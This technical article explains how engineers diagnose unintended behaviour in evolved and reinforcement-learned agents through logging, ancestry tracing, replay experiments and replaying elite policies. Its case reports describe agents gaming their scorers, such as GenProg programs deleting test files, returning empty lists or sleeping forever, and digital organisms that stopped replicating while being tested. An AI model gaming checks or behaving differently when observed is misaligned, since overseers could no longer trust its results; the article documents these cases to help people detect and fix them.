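# Diagnosing unintended agent behaviour by replaying and inspecting elite policies: methods and their limits

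## Elites, fitness scores and what a diagnosis must explain

Engineers often produce the controllers of robots, game players and other software agents by automatic search. They write a program that scores an agent's performance, and an optimiser repeatedly alters the agent to raise the score. The result is a policy, a rule that picks the agent's next action from what it observes. In most current work the policy is a neural network with thousands or millions of weights. Because nobody wrote the rule by hand, engineers cannot look up why the agent acts as it does. When an agent scores well in a way its designers did not intend, they have to study it much as a biologist studies an animal, by keeping records, watching it, changing its surroundings and taking it apart.

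Reading the optimiser's code is little help, because for many programs the only way to learn the outcome is to run them. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) describe this as a well-known result in computer science in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*.

### How a robot evolves a gait

A designer wants a simulated two-legged robot to walk. A small neural network controls the robot, turning sensor readings of its joint angles, body tilt and foot contact with the ground into motor commands. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of, say, 200 networks with different random weights. The computer runs each network in the simulator for ten seconds and scores it with a fitness function, an automatic measure that stands in for what the designer wants. Here the score is the distance in metres from the robot's starting point to its final position. Almost all of the 200 networks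 make the robot fall over immediately, while a few make it lurch half a metre first.

The algorithm now ranks the population and keeps the top 20 as parents. To fill the next population, it repeatedly picks a parent at random, copies its weights and adds a small random number to each, a step called mutation. Many algorithms also combine the weights of two parents. Most mutants do worse than their parents, but a few get a little further. One round of scoring, selecting and copying is a generation, and *Neuroevolution in Games* (2014) reports that researchers typically run hundreds or thousands of them. By then the best robots might cover a dozen metres, although the program scores only distance and nobody has specified a gait.

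Because mutation is random, every copy of a good network may turn out worse than the original, and the algorithm could lose its best network. Many versions therefore keep elites, top-scoring individuals that pass into the next generation unchanged. A candidate can also rank first because of a lucky trial. The simple genetic algorithm in *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017) deals with this by running the leading candidates 30 more times each and making the one with the highest average the elite. Without such a check, a robot with a record score may fall over when its saved policy is run again.

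The elite is a natural place to start looking for unintended behaviour because selection favours anything that raises the score, whether skill or a scoring error. Errors that inflate scores are therefore likely to be concentrated at the top of the ranking. Some algorithms keep many elites at once. MAP-Elites, one of the best known, divides possible behaviour into types and stores the top scorer of each type in an archive. For a walking robot, the types might be defined by the proportion of time each foot touches the ground.

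Other experiments have no explicit fitness function. Their individuals are small self-copying programs that compete for memory or processor time, and the ones that copy themselves most successfully spread. Researchers use these digital organisms mainly to study evolution itself. Nobody sets the organisms a task, so their behaviour counts as unintended when it departs from what the experimenter expected.

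Reinforcement learning usually trains one network instead of a population. The robot might receive a small reward for every centimetre it moves forward, and the algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to high reward more likely. According to *Playing Atari with Six Neurons* (2018), a key difference is that an evolutionary algorithm changes networks only between trials, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning can update the network at every time step.

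An evolutionary run can leave an investigator with a family tree of individuals, each with a score for its whole trial. Reinforcement learning can leave successive saved versions of one network and a record of when reward arrived. The unintended behaviour is much the same, however. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 paper that also covers reinforcement learning and language models, describes simulated bodies that move around without using their feet under both methods.

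### Where unintended behaviour comes from

Behaviour is unintended when it earns a high score in a way the designer did not have in mind. Because this depends on someone's expectations, the agent may have nothing unusual inside it. Most cases come from four sources, and an invented example illustrates each.

- The score omits part of the intention. A delivery robot scored only on distance bounds down the track and shakes its parcel to pieces.
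- The simulator or the scorer has a bug. A robot catches its toe in a seam between two floor tiles, and a faulty collision routine flings it to the finish.
- The test contains an accidental regularity. Every practice course bends left after three seconds, so the robot turns left at three seconds whatever its camera picks up.
- The solution is legitimate and nobody expected it. A robot goes sideways like a crab, and with hips like its own, sideways really is the fastest and steadiest way to travel.

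An exploit gets a high score by using a loophole in the score, a bug, or a flaw in the test. The crab-like gait uses none of these, so it is unintended but not an exploit, and a designer who "fixes" it throws away a good result. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right action during training but is not what the task is about. The robot on the bending course relies on one such cue, elapsed time.

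There is no standard classification, and other authors divide the cases differently. Lehman and colleagues sort theirs into misspecified fitness functions, bugs that evolution exposed, results that exceeded expectations, and resemblances to biology. They group accidental regularities with misspecified fitness functions. Keeping the two apart is useful in practice, because rewriting the distance score won't stop the course from bending left after three seconds. Dharna and colleagues divide what they call reward hacking into two overlapping groups, one for flawed rewards and one for environments with too few constraints, while *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists six categories.

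The borders between these categories are also blurred, because the score and the environment together define the task. Dharna and colleagues acknowledge this. In one case, game-playing agents won by running out of the zone where the learned policy had control. They classify this as an environmental weakness because the researchers repaired the environment. Had the researchers added a penalty to the reward instead, the same behaviour would have been classified under flawed rewards. Such labels are convenient for sorting cases, but they partly depend on which repair was chosen and do not explain the behaviour.

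### Three questions

A full diagnosis identifies what the agent does, which feature of the environment or the score rewards that behaviour, and what inside the agent produces it. The last two are the causes of the behaviour, and together they make up its mechanism.

Suppose that after 500 generations the elite covers 14 metres. The designer replays it, which means running the saved policy again to watch or record it, and the robot hops on its left leg with the right leg tucked up. The replay shows how the robot moves, at least in this trial.

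The video fits several explanations of why hopping scores best. Hopping may be the fastest gait for this body, and the designer, who wanted a walk, may have forgotten to make the score depend on both legs. The simulator may compute too little friction for a foot that lands flat, so that the robot slides forward without effort after every hop. Or an error in a set-up file may have tilted the floor by one degree, and a robot hopping on its left leg copes with the tilt better than a walking one. To choose between these explanations, the designer has to change something, for example by correcting the friction or levelling the floor, and see whether hopping still scores best.

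Suspected simulator bugs can sometimes be tested without the agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking whether a scripted policy can reproduce the impossible behaviour. If a short list of hand-written motor commands produces the same impossible slide, the simulator is at fault, regardless of what the network is doing.

Knowing why hopping raises fitness does not tell the designer how the network produces it. The network might generate a fixed rhythm and ignore every sensor, or it might drive the leg downwards whenever the left foot's contact sensor switches on. On an even floor at a steady pace, the two designs could produce identical hops, but they would behave differently if the robot met a stone. If the hopping robot loses its advantage on a level floor, the designer has good evidence that the tilt made hopping advantageous. The network may still not sense the tilt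 at all, because a fixed rhythm that happened to suit a tilted floor would have been selected just as easily.

How much a diagnosis must explain depends on its purpose. Knowing what rewards the hopping may be enough to stop it in the next run. Predicting how this particular robot will behave on a staircase requires some knowledge of its network, or at least of how the network responds to new conditions.

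Asking how a behaviour raises fitness also assumes that it does. Evolution can preserve features that add nothing to fitness. Lehman and colleagues describe a simulated swimmer with a small useless fin, left over because mutations in that system could shrink body parts but never delete them. An observer who assumes that every feature of an elite has a function will attribute functions to features that have none.

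In practice, investigations often stop before they fully explain a behaviour. Dharna and colleagues describe a case in simulated robot control where a third network, meant to set fair tests for two learners, appeared to test one much harder than the other. The researchers could see why this raised the network's reward, which grew with the gap between the learners' scores, but they never fully determined how it told the learners apart. They guessed that the learners had developed different patterns of movement that the network could recognise, but they did not confirm this.

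### What the 2018 collection can support

The main written source of such cases from evolutionary computation is the collection by Lehman and colleagues. Before it, most of the stories circulated by word of mouth in research groups and conference talks. The organisers sent an open call to digital-evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The anecdotes are first-hand accounts of work by more than 50 researchers, and everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author.

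The paper gives three reasons why so little of this had been published. Surprise is subjective, and many scientists think it has no place in a research article. The odd result was usually irrelevant to the study or an obstacle to it. Authors also conventionally report the final successful experiment as if it were the only one. All three reasons are plausible, and they mean that a search of published papers would badly undercount these events, so an open call was a sensible alternative.

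The collection is strong evidence that a behaviour can occur. One well-attested case would be enough to establish that evolved creatures exploit errors in simulated physics, and the collection has several from separate simulators. It is also the best available record of how researchers found out what was happening, because many contributors describe what first struck them as odd and what they did next. These accounts deserve slightly more caution because they are recollections, some of them decades old, of stories that people had told many times, and retelling tends to make the route from puzzle to answer seem more direct than it was. Lehman and colleagues do warn of hindsight bias, but their concern is that readers who know the explanation will think the result was easier to foresee than it was.

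The collection provides almost no evidence of how often surprises occur. Nobody knows how many experiments the people on those mailing lists had run, so there is no total to divide by, and 32 out of 90 is only the editors' acceptance rate. The paper nevertheless concludes that the number and variety of its examples suggest surprise is common in digital evolution. The variety is good evidence that surprises occur across many systems and laboratories, but it cannot show whether they occur in one run in five or one in five thousand. The paper proposes surveying practitioners to measure how often they experience surprise, but concedes that such a survey would still rely on self-reports.

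The collection is also a biased sample. A behaviour got in only if someone noticed it, understood it well enough to make a story of it, remembered it, saw the call for submissions and wrote it up, and the editors then liked it. Most of those steps favour vivid cases with satisfying solutions. Puzzles that a team abandoned, or patched without understanding, were much less likely to be included. A reader who relies on the collection alone will probably think diagnosis is easier than it is.

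Unintended behaviour that nobody notices goes unreported, and of the four sources, accidental regularities are probably the most undercounted. People notice when a physics bug throws a robot across the room. But a robot that turns left three seconds into each run, on a course that always bends left, looks competent on video and scores well, so it is recorded as a success unless someone tests it on a different course.

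The 2026 sequel contains 26 anecdotes, 16 of them new and 10 from the public record. The organisers asked for surprising behaviour, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and also approached researchers they thought likely to have a story, including some who had told them one over drinks at a conference. This is a reasonable way to gather warnings, but it makes the mix of cases an even poorer guide to what a typical run produces.

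Anecdotes don't record how many runs showed no unintended behaviour, so rates have to come from another kind of study. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) notes that people found most known cases after training or deployment. It instead sets up a small cleaning task with a deliberate gap between score and intention, so that a remedy's effect on that gap can be measured exactly. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) measures how prone language models are to such behaviour in eight settings, three of which are coding tasks. Studies like these require the experimenter to know what sort of loophole to look for before the first run. Loopholes that nobody has thought of come to light only when someone notices something odd in an ordinary run.

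## Records of the run: per-generation statistics and ancestry

Whether anyone notices something odd in an ordinary run depends a good deal on what the program saved during it. An evolutionary algorithm can save everything, including each individual's parents. McPhee, Finzel and colleagues (2016), in *A detailed analysis of a PushGP run*, observe that researchers often throw this data away and keep summary statistics and performance plots. For the walking robot, a curve of best scores and a copy of the winner would be enough to report that it covered 14 metres, but little help in finding out when the population began to hop or which ancestor hopped first.

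### What to save in each generation

The best score describes only one individual, so the median is worth logging too, along with a measure of spread such as the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles. If one robot finds a trick, the best score jumps at once and the median follows some generations later, when the robot's descendants have filled the population. If both jump in the same generation, the trick has had no time to spread by inheritance, and the designer should check whether something changed for every robot at once. The median is safer than the mean for this purpose. If a physics bug throws one robot a kilometre down the track, the mean for 200 robots rises by five metres, while the median hardly changes.

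Many scores combine several terms, and the total can rise while one term gets worse. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) splits the fitness of digital organisms into two factors: how efficiently an organism copied itself, and how much extra computing time it earned by performing calculations. In 13 of the 23 populations that evolved the hardest calculation, the mutation that completed it made copying less efficient. Overall fitness still rose, so a log of fitness alone would have shown only an improvement. It is also useful to record quantities outside the score, such as peak force, body height and the share of time each foot spends on the ground. These take almost no resources to save, and an investigator can use them to check whether a high score is physically believable.

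A log of diversity should cover both genomes and behaviour. When one family takes over a population, the genomes become more alike over several generations. If every individual suddenly scores well but the genomes are as varied as before, a takeover is a poor explanation.

Run time and error messages can reveal trouble that the scores do not show. In genetic programming, where the evolving individuals are computer programs, researchers found that the programs kept growing until they took so long to run that the search became extremely slow. Much of the code could be deleted without changing what the programs did. Lehman and colleagues explain that this useless code protected a program's offspring, because a random change was more likely to hit code that did nothing. Selection therefore favoured the useless code even though it did not help any program solve its task.

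The random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random choices in a run, takes only a few bytes and may be the most valuable item in the log. Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, recommend first running an experiment without detailed logging, then rerunning it with the same seed and detailed logging if something interesting happens. This works only if the system reproduces a run exactly. Different library versions, or parallel processors that add numbers in a different order, can introduce tiny differences that make the second run diverge from the first. It is prudent to test that a run can be reproduced before relying on this method.

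Finally, each individual needs an identity number, the numbers of its parents and a note of the operation that produced it.

### Plotting behaviour beside the score

A behaviour characterisation is a short numerical summary of what an agent did, such as the position where it finished. *VINE* (Wang, Clune and Stanley, 2018) presents a tool that plots these summaries for every individual in every generation. Its main example is a simulated humanoid that has to walk. The optimiser is an evolution strategy, which keeps one parent network, makes many randomly altered copies of it, scores them, and combines their weights into the next parent, giving better-scoring copies more influence.

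In the plot, each copy is a dot at the point on the ground where its humanoid ended up. The dot's colour changes with each generation, and its intensity shows the copy's fitness rank within that generation, in five bands. A second graph shows the parent's fitness over time. The user can step through the generations and watch the dots move while following the fitness curve. Clicking on a dot shows that copy's score and details of its behaviour, and an extension plays a video of the selected agent.

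Unlike a curve of best scores, the cloud of final positions clearly shows when a population has split into two groups that score equally well but finish in different places, or when three individuals have landed far from everyone else. But it shows only differences that the logged summary records. A robot that hops 14 metres and one that walks 14 metres in the same direction appear as the same dot. To tell them apart, the designer would have to log something like foot contact, and would need a reason to think of it before the run.

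A richer summary of each agent reduces this problem but is harder to plot. Wang and colleagues can also record an agent's position at each of 1,000 time steps, but the resulting 2,000 numbers are too many to plot directly, so the tool compresses them to two dimensions. Different compression methods give different plots, and the tool shows several side by side. For the Atari game Frostbite, they summarised each agent by the 128 values in the game's memory at the end of play. Over the course of evolution, the dots drifted to the left of the plot and formed clusters. The direction of this drift has no meaning in the game, and the researchers matched the clusters to different ways for a game to end by watching videos of the agents. The plot is most useful for choosing which individuals to watch. Wang and colleagues give examples of this use but do not test whether people who use the tool catch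 more exploits than people who don't.

### Scores that look too good

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve control software for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable wound on two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums to stop the aircraft quickly and smoothly. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but evolution produced nearly perfect solutions almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

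Lehman and colleagues report that a search for bugs in the evolutionary algorithm found none, and the physics simulator was suspected next. The evolved software was applying a force too large for the computer to store, so the value overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. Because the score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot, a force of zero received a perfect score. Logging the braking performance and the calculated force separately would probably have exposed the contradiction sooner, since a bomber cannot stop quickly without a large force acting on it.

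Early success is a warning sign only if the task is hard, and people misjudge difficulty. One quick check is to look at the random individuals in the first generation, which evolution has not yet shaped. If some of them already score close to the maximum, either the task is easy or the scorer is faulty. Comparing their scores with those of a simple hand-written controller helps to decide which.

A value far outside the earlier range deserves the same suspicion. Peter Krcah, who was evolving creatures to jump, found in the output of one experiment that some individuals were extremely tall and had improved their jumps nearly tenfold. He had good reason from these numbers to look at the creatures, but he learned that they were somersaulting instead of jumping only when he watched them.

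Many perfect scores appearing at once are a different kind of warning. GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code, and its fitness function counts how many tests a program passes. In one set of experiments, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect solutions suddenly appeared. The researchers read the programs and found that they were still broken. One of them had deleted the text files when it ran, and without those files the test function gave perfect scores to it and the others.

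Most of those programs had nothing in their own code that explained the score, so a researcher who studied one of them closely, or compared it with its parents, would have been studying the wrong program. The order in which the programs ran and any messages about missing files would have been more informative, because the first perfect score should fall at or just after the deletion.

GenProg also produced exploits that would be much harder to notice in the scores. MIT Lincoln Labs tested it on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which the tests accepted as sorted. In another project, the fitness function limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time. A program can pass tricks like these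 to its offspring, so they could spread through a population as fast as a real repair. The signs would be elsewhere in the log, such as an output of length zero or a program that takes minutes of elapsed time but almost no processor time. According to Lehman and colleagues, changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviours eventually led to properly repaired programs in all three cases.

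### How quickly a good individual can spread

Knowing how fast inheritance could have spread perfect scores helps in judging whether they appeared too quickly. Suppose a population of 100 has one individual that is better than the other 99. The algorithm fills each place in the next generation by a tournament of two, drawing two individuals at random and copying the better one. For now, this example leaves out mutation and crossover, so every copy is exact.

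An inferior individual can win a place only if both individuals drawn are inferior, so if Q is the inferior share of the population, the expected share in the next generation is Q². Q starts at 0.99, and after t generations it is 0.99 raised to the power 2^t. The superior individual and its copies make up the rest.

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
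| Expected copies of the best individual | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 15 | 28 | 47 | 72 | 92 | 99 |

Goldberg and Deb (1991), in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, derive a general formula for this takeover time. They count a takeover as complete when all but one of the n individuals are copies of the best, so the inferior share has fallen to 1/n. With tournaments of size s, that happens when

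(1 − 1/n)^(s^t) = 1/n.

Taking logarithms of both sides, and using the fact that ln(1 − 1/n) is close to −1/n when n is large, gives s^t ≈ n ln n. Taking logarithms again gives

t ≈ (ln n + ln ln n) / ln s.

For n = 100 and s = 2, this is (4.61 + 1.53) / 0.69, or about 8.85 generations, which agrees with the table. Goldberg and Deb also found good agreement between their equation and a simulation with a population of 256 and tournaments of three.

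The answer depends heavily on the method of selection. With tournaments of eight, the same formula gives about three generations. In the walking-robot algorithm, which keeps the top 20 of 200 as parents, one superior robot would have about ten children in the next generation. Those ten would make up half of the following parents, and by the third generation the whole population could descend from that one robot. Using this reasoning as an alarm therefore requires calculating the figure for the specific algorithm.

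Real runs also depart from the expected values. Harmful mutations slow the spread of a good individual by making many of its offspring worse than their parent. Luck matters most while there is only one copy. With 100 tournaments of two and no elites, the best individual has about a 13% chance of never entering a tournament and so vanishing after one generation. Goldberg and Deb warn that such chance effects are strong and easy to underestimate. *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) proposes ways to measure them for several selection methods.

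Even with these complications, copying cannot plausibly take a population from no perfect scores to 60 in one generation under tournaments of two, because one perfect individual would leave only about two copies. If the 60 are unrelated or only distantly related, they are also unlikely to have made the same discovery independently in the same generation. A better explanation is something they share, most obviously the scorer. A quick test is to restore the test files and rescore the individuals one at a time, along with a program that does nothing. If that program also gets a perfect score, the scorer is broken.

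Without the record of parents, the number of perfect scores in the run that McPhee and colleagues analysed would have looked suspicious. Thirteen of the 1,000 programs in one generation were perfect, and no earlier program had been. Most of the 13 reduced to the same short program once the researchers removed unnecessary code. The one they traced also passed test cases that were not used to evolve it. Its parent was one changed instruction away from a solution, and several relatives of a nearly finished program can easily complete it at about the same time.

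### When the curves look normal

A run can go wrong without any of these signs. If the suspected friction error in the walking robot's simulator is real, it could let robots slide a few centimetres further in each generation, and the best and median scores would rise steadily together over hundreds of generations. Robots that were learning to walk would produce the same graph. A smooth curve is therefore evidence that the optimiser is improving the score, but it doesn't show whether the task has been solved.

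Flat stretches in fitness can also be misleading. In a genetic programming run, Ferguson and Lalejini found that a population could become more likely to reach a solution without becoming fitter. A researcher who looked only for jumps in fitness would miss these changes, although later success may have depended on them.

### Tracing a behaviour to an ancestor

Once investigators know which behaviour to look for, they can use the record of parents to trace its origin. They start with the individual that shows the behaviour and follow its ancestry back to the start of the run. They then test these ancestors to find the earliest one that shows the behaviour, and list the differences between it and its parent. Finally, they undo those differences one at a time to see whether the behaviour disappears.

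For the hopping robot, the test might be whether the right foot touches the ground for less than 5% of the trial. Each ancestor should have several trials, since one that stumbles in a single trial could pass by accident. Testing an ancestor halfway along the lineage and then searching only the half where the change must lie saves time, but it is safe only if the behaviour never disappears and returns.

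The best-known study of this kind, by Lenski and colleagues, used a platform called Avida. Each population started as 3,600 identical copies of a 50-instruction program that could only copy itself. Copying errors introduced mutations. A program could earn extra computing time by performing any of nine logical operations on 32-bit strings. The hardest operation, EQU, earned the most. It outputs a 1 wherever two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations run under the same conditions.

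In one of these populations, the researchers reconstructed the entire lineage of the most common organism at the end of the run. The lineage contained 344 steps at which an offspring differed genetically from its parent, and EQU first appeared at step 111. Of the steps up to that point, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps were mild, but two cut fitness by more than half. One of these two, step 110, came immediately before EQU appeared and destroyed the organism's ability to perform a simpler operation.

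The harmful mutation might have survived by luck, carried along by the very valuable one that followed it, or EQU might have depended on it. To find out, Lenski and colleagues took the first organism that could perform EQU and reversed only the mutation from step 110. The organism could no longer perform EQU, so the new operation needed both changes. In five populations, including this one, the mutation just before EQU had been harmful, and in three of the five EQU depended on it.

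An investigator who stops at the step where a behaviour first appears will often find only the last of the changes that produced it. Lenski and colleagues took the first organism that could perform EQU, replaced each instruction in turn with one that did nothing, and found that EQU needed 35 of the 60 instructions. Of these, 27 had evolved during the run, and 26 of those 27 were present before any organism in the lineage could perform EQU.

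Undoing changes one at a time can also mislead when changes are redundant. If either of two mutations is enough to make a robot hop, removing just one leaves it hopping, so each looks irrelevant when tested alone. Lenski and colleagues had the same problem when they disabled single instructions in one evolved program, because redundant parts hid how much code it used. Investigators can solve this by testing every combination of changes, but only when a step contains a few, since three changes give eight combinations and 20 give more than a million.

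Tracing a behaviour to a single change is much harder in neural networks. In Avida, 103 of the 111 steps leading to EQU were single mutations, so there was usually only one change to undo. The walking-robot algorithm alters every weight at once, so for a network with 5,000 weights each step in the lineage contains 5,000 changes, and the hopping may depend on many of them together. An investigator can restore the parent's weights one layer at a time, or shrink the whole mutation gradually until the hopping stops, but these tests are much less precise. The evolution strategy in VINE combines the weights of many offspring at every step, so no single offspring determines the next parent. Reinforcement learning has a similar limitation. Saved versions of the network may show that hopping began between updates 40,000 and 41,000, but those thousand updates may have changed every weight.

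Ancestry records can also help prevent an exploit during a run. Charles Ofria's digital organisms had evolved to stop replicating while they were being tested. He finally kept their replication rates from rising by tracking the rates along each lineage and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

### Two parents and a great deal of data

Avida's organisms have one parent each, so a lineage is a single chain, but when individuals have two parents, the number of ancestors multiplies with each generation back. McPhee and colleagues examined this in one short run, where the task was to evolve a program that replaces every space in a text with a line break and reports the number of other characters. The run succeeded after 20 generations, and they stored all 21,000 individuals in a graph database, which is designed for following links between records.

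The 13 successful programs had 394 ancestors, including the programs themselves. The researchers chose one winner, whose genome had 194 instructions, and removed everything it did not need, leaving nine. They traced those nine back through the run and found that only 73 individuals had helped pass them on. Some of the other ancestors had contributed nothing when two parents were combined, and others had contributed code that a later change removed.

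Work on symbolic regression, in which programs evolve to fit a formula to data, provides similar evidence. *On the Effectiveness of Genetic Operations in Symbolic Regression* (2021) reports that only about 13% of the best individual's ancestors contributed to its final structure in one version of the algorithm, and about 4% in another. A family tree alone therefore exaggerates how many ancestors mattered. To identify the ones that did, the investigator must already know which parts of the final program produce its behaviour.

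The tree can also leave out individuals that affected the outcome. McPhee and colleagues used lexicase selection, which compares programs one test case at a time rather than by total error. A program that leaves no descendants can still change which others become parents by beating some of them on a test case. The program that deleted GenProg's target files affected other programs even more directly, through the scorer, and no record of parents would show it.

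Saving every individual's weights is easy for small networks but can be impractical for large ones. Two hundred robots over 500 generations make 100,000 individuals. If each has 1,000 weights, at four bytes per weight, saving them all takes about 400 megabytes. Networks with four million weights would need 1.6 terabytes. Parent numbers and scores take only a few megabytes in either case, so there is good reason to keep them. If mutation is the only source of change, a program can save the random seed of each mutation instead of the weights, then rebuild any ancestor by reapplying the mutations in order. Large family trees are also manageable. *Visualizing genetic programming ancestries* describes graphs of the ancestors of successful individuals in runs of up to 300,000 individuals.

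Another common way to save space is to delete branches of the family tree once they have no living members. Ferguson and Lalejini note that this works best when each individual has one parent, because recombination makes it harder to prune the tree efficiently. The deleted branches may include ones an investigator later wants to see, such as that of an early robot that exploited the floor and then died out.

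### Running evolution again from an ancestor

A lineage records only what happened in one run, so it cannot show whether the behaviour was almost certain to evolve or depended on a rare accident. That difference affects where a designer should look for the cause. Ferguson and Lalejini describe a way to find out, called a replay experiment, which they borrow from laboratory work on bacteria. "Replay" here means repeating the evolution, not the behaviour of one saved policy.

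The researcher restarts the run many times from a saved population, with a different random seed each time, counts how often the outcome appears, and then repeats this from a later point in the original run. If a run lasted 1,000 generations, restarts from generation 300 should continue for 700 generations and those from generation 450 for 550, so that all have the same total time. If the robots evolve hopping in 5% of restarts from generation 300 and 60% of restarts from generation 450, something in those 150 generations made hopping much more likely, even if no robot hopped until generation 500. More restarts from points in between can narrow down when this happened. Ferguson and Lalejini call such a change a potentiating event, and the change that produces the behaviour an actualising event.

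When two mutations occur in the same step, restarting the run from the parent and from the offspring measures only their joint effect. The researcher can separate the two effects by starting from individuals that never existed in the run, such as the parent with only one of the mutations.

Restarting takes considerable computation. Ten starting points with 50 restarts each require 500 further runs, although most are shorter than the original. Ferguson and Lalejini also recommend saving complete populations for this purpose where possible, because restarts from a sample can give biased results. They advise against the method when the outcome is common. If all 50 populations find a solution from the same start, there is no special event to explain in any one history.

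This suggests an easy first step in diagnosing unintended behaviour, which is to repeat the whole run several times with new seeds. If nearly every run ends in hopping, the designer should look at the robot's body, the score and the simulator before spending weeks on one robot's ancestors. Lenski and colleagues compared sets of runs in this way to learn about their scoring. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when they rewarded all nine operations, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only EQU. The lineage shows that simpler operations came before EQU, but only the comparison showed how much the rewards for them mattered.

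All of these methods need a clear test for whether the behaviour is present. Lenski and colleagues had an ideal one, since an organism either output the correct 32 bits or did not. The designer of the walking robot starts with only a score of 14 metres, which doesn't show how the robot used its feet. The designer can't search for the first ancestor that hopped until someone has discovered that the robot hops.

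## Replaying the best individuals

Researchers usually discover unintended behaviour, such as hopping, by watching the robot. In the University of Tsukuba's *EC surprising us again* (2026), a supervisor recalls giving a student a simple first task in evolving soft robots, which are simulated creatures with flexible bodies. The student sent back a graph of the best score in each generation, which started low, climbed and levelled off, as it should when a genetic algorithm is working. But the supervisor knew the problem was tricky and asked for a video of the best robot. In the video, the robot flew away because of a bug in the physics simulation.

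The post does not identify the bug, but the video was enough to stop the project from going wrong. The student's next step was to try a more elaborate algorithm that was supposed to evolve more reliable robots. Because the simulator let robots fly, comparing the two algorithms might have shown only which one exploited the bug sooner.

### Saving a policy so that it can run again

Replaying a policy often requires more than the network's weights. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) evolved networks to play eight Atari games. Each network rescales its internal signals using statistics from 128 game states, which the program collects by playing at random before training starts. Without those states, the same weights would produce a different policy.

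The exact version of the environment matters as much. Researchers usually run Atari games through a program called the Arcade Learning Environment, and *First return, then explore* (2020) describes two faults in that program's version of Montezuma's Revenge. When the score passes a million, the counter rolls over and the software records this as a reward of minus one million. The software also stops an agent on its last life from moving up a level, which doesn't happen in the original game. The researchers patched the first fault and, for one version of their algorithm, avoided the second by ending the game at the first death. A saved policy could score very differently with and without these changes, so the record should include any patches and the rule for ending a trial.

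A replay also needs the seeds and the starting state. Chrabaszcz and colleagues begin each game with a random number of idle actions, up to 30, and the length of this wait slightly changes the game that follows.

### An exact replay and a fresh run

The first task is to reproduce the original score. If a walking robot covered 14.2 metres in the trial that made it an elite, it should cover 14.2 metres again when replayed with the same seed and starting state. If it covers 11, something is missing from the record, and the video shows a different trial from the one that earned the score.

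The designer should then run the same policy on perhaps 30 fresh seeds. The exact replay shows how the robot got that particular score, while the fresh runs show what the policy usually does. An exploit that depends on a coincidence, such as a toe landing in a seam between two tiles, may appear in the exact replay and in none of the fresh runs, so the designer needs the replay to find it and the fresh runs to see that it is rare.

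Chrabaszcz and colleagues found that the same network's score could vary widely with the starting conditions. Their best network for Breakout, a game in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, sometimes made a hole at one side of the wall and shot the ball through it, which earns many points quickly. It soon lost with only a few points when it began from other starting conditions. It averaged 105.7 points over 30 games, with a standard deviation of 158.

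Replaying a policy with a new seed is informative only if the seed changes something that affects the policy's behaviour. After an hour of training, three networks that the same team evolved for the game Q\*bert each got the same score in all 30 of their test games (8,000, 6,625 and 5,850 points respectively). The random wait evidently made no difference to their scores, so 30 games gave little more information about these networks than one.

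### Why the best score usually falls

Even an elite policy that exploits no loophole tends to score lower when it is replayed. If all 200 robots in a generation have a true average score of 100, and luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each trial, any given robot has about a one in 300 chance of scoring above 127. The odds are about even that at least one of the 200 will do so, and the best score in such a generation averages about 127. When the designer runs the winner again, it will average about 100, because its high score was due to luck.

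The effect grows with the number of individuals. With ten robots the best score would average about 115, and with 1,000 about 132. A larger population can therefore produce a higher best score without producing a better robot.

In most real populations some individuals are better than others, so only part of the winner's lead is luck. If the true scores also follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, the scores from single trials have a standard deviation of about 14, and the best score averages about 139. Half of that lead is real, so the winner will average about 119 on fresh runs.

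A fall in the score is therefore no evidence of an exploit. Thirty new runs that were not used to pick the winner will usually bring the estimate within a few points of the true average. If the designer chooses the best of ten equally good finalists by their averages over 30 runs, the winner's average will still be nearly three points too high. The problem is worse in algorithms that keep an elite's old score instead of retesting the elite, because a robot with a lucky score of 127 can hold its place for many generations against better robots.

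The individual scores are worth looking at as well as their average. Thirty scores scattered around 100 suggest ordinary random variation. If 25 are near 90 and five are near 400, the policy is probably doing two different things, and the designer should watch a run from each group.

### What to put on the screen

Playback at normal speed usually shows what kind of movement the robot makes, and slow motion usually shows how the robot makes it. If the designer suspects a physics bug, they should render every step of the simulation. If each step lasts a millisecond, a video at 30 frames per second leaves out about 32 of every 33 steps, so a foot could sink into the floor and bounce out between two frames.

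A running display of each part of the score shows when the points arrive, which can help expose faults in the reward. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) describes an agent that was playing the game Asterix almost perfectly, although its score climbed to a million and then collapsed to random values between zero and a million, as if training had gone wrong. The emulator, the program that imitates the Atari console, was sending a reward of minus one million each time the score reached a million. With the reward on the screen, a viewer would see a huge loss arrive while nothing bad was happening in the game. The paper recommends tracking very large negative rewards to detect the same fault elsewhere.

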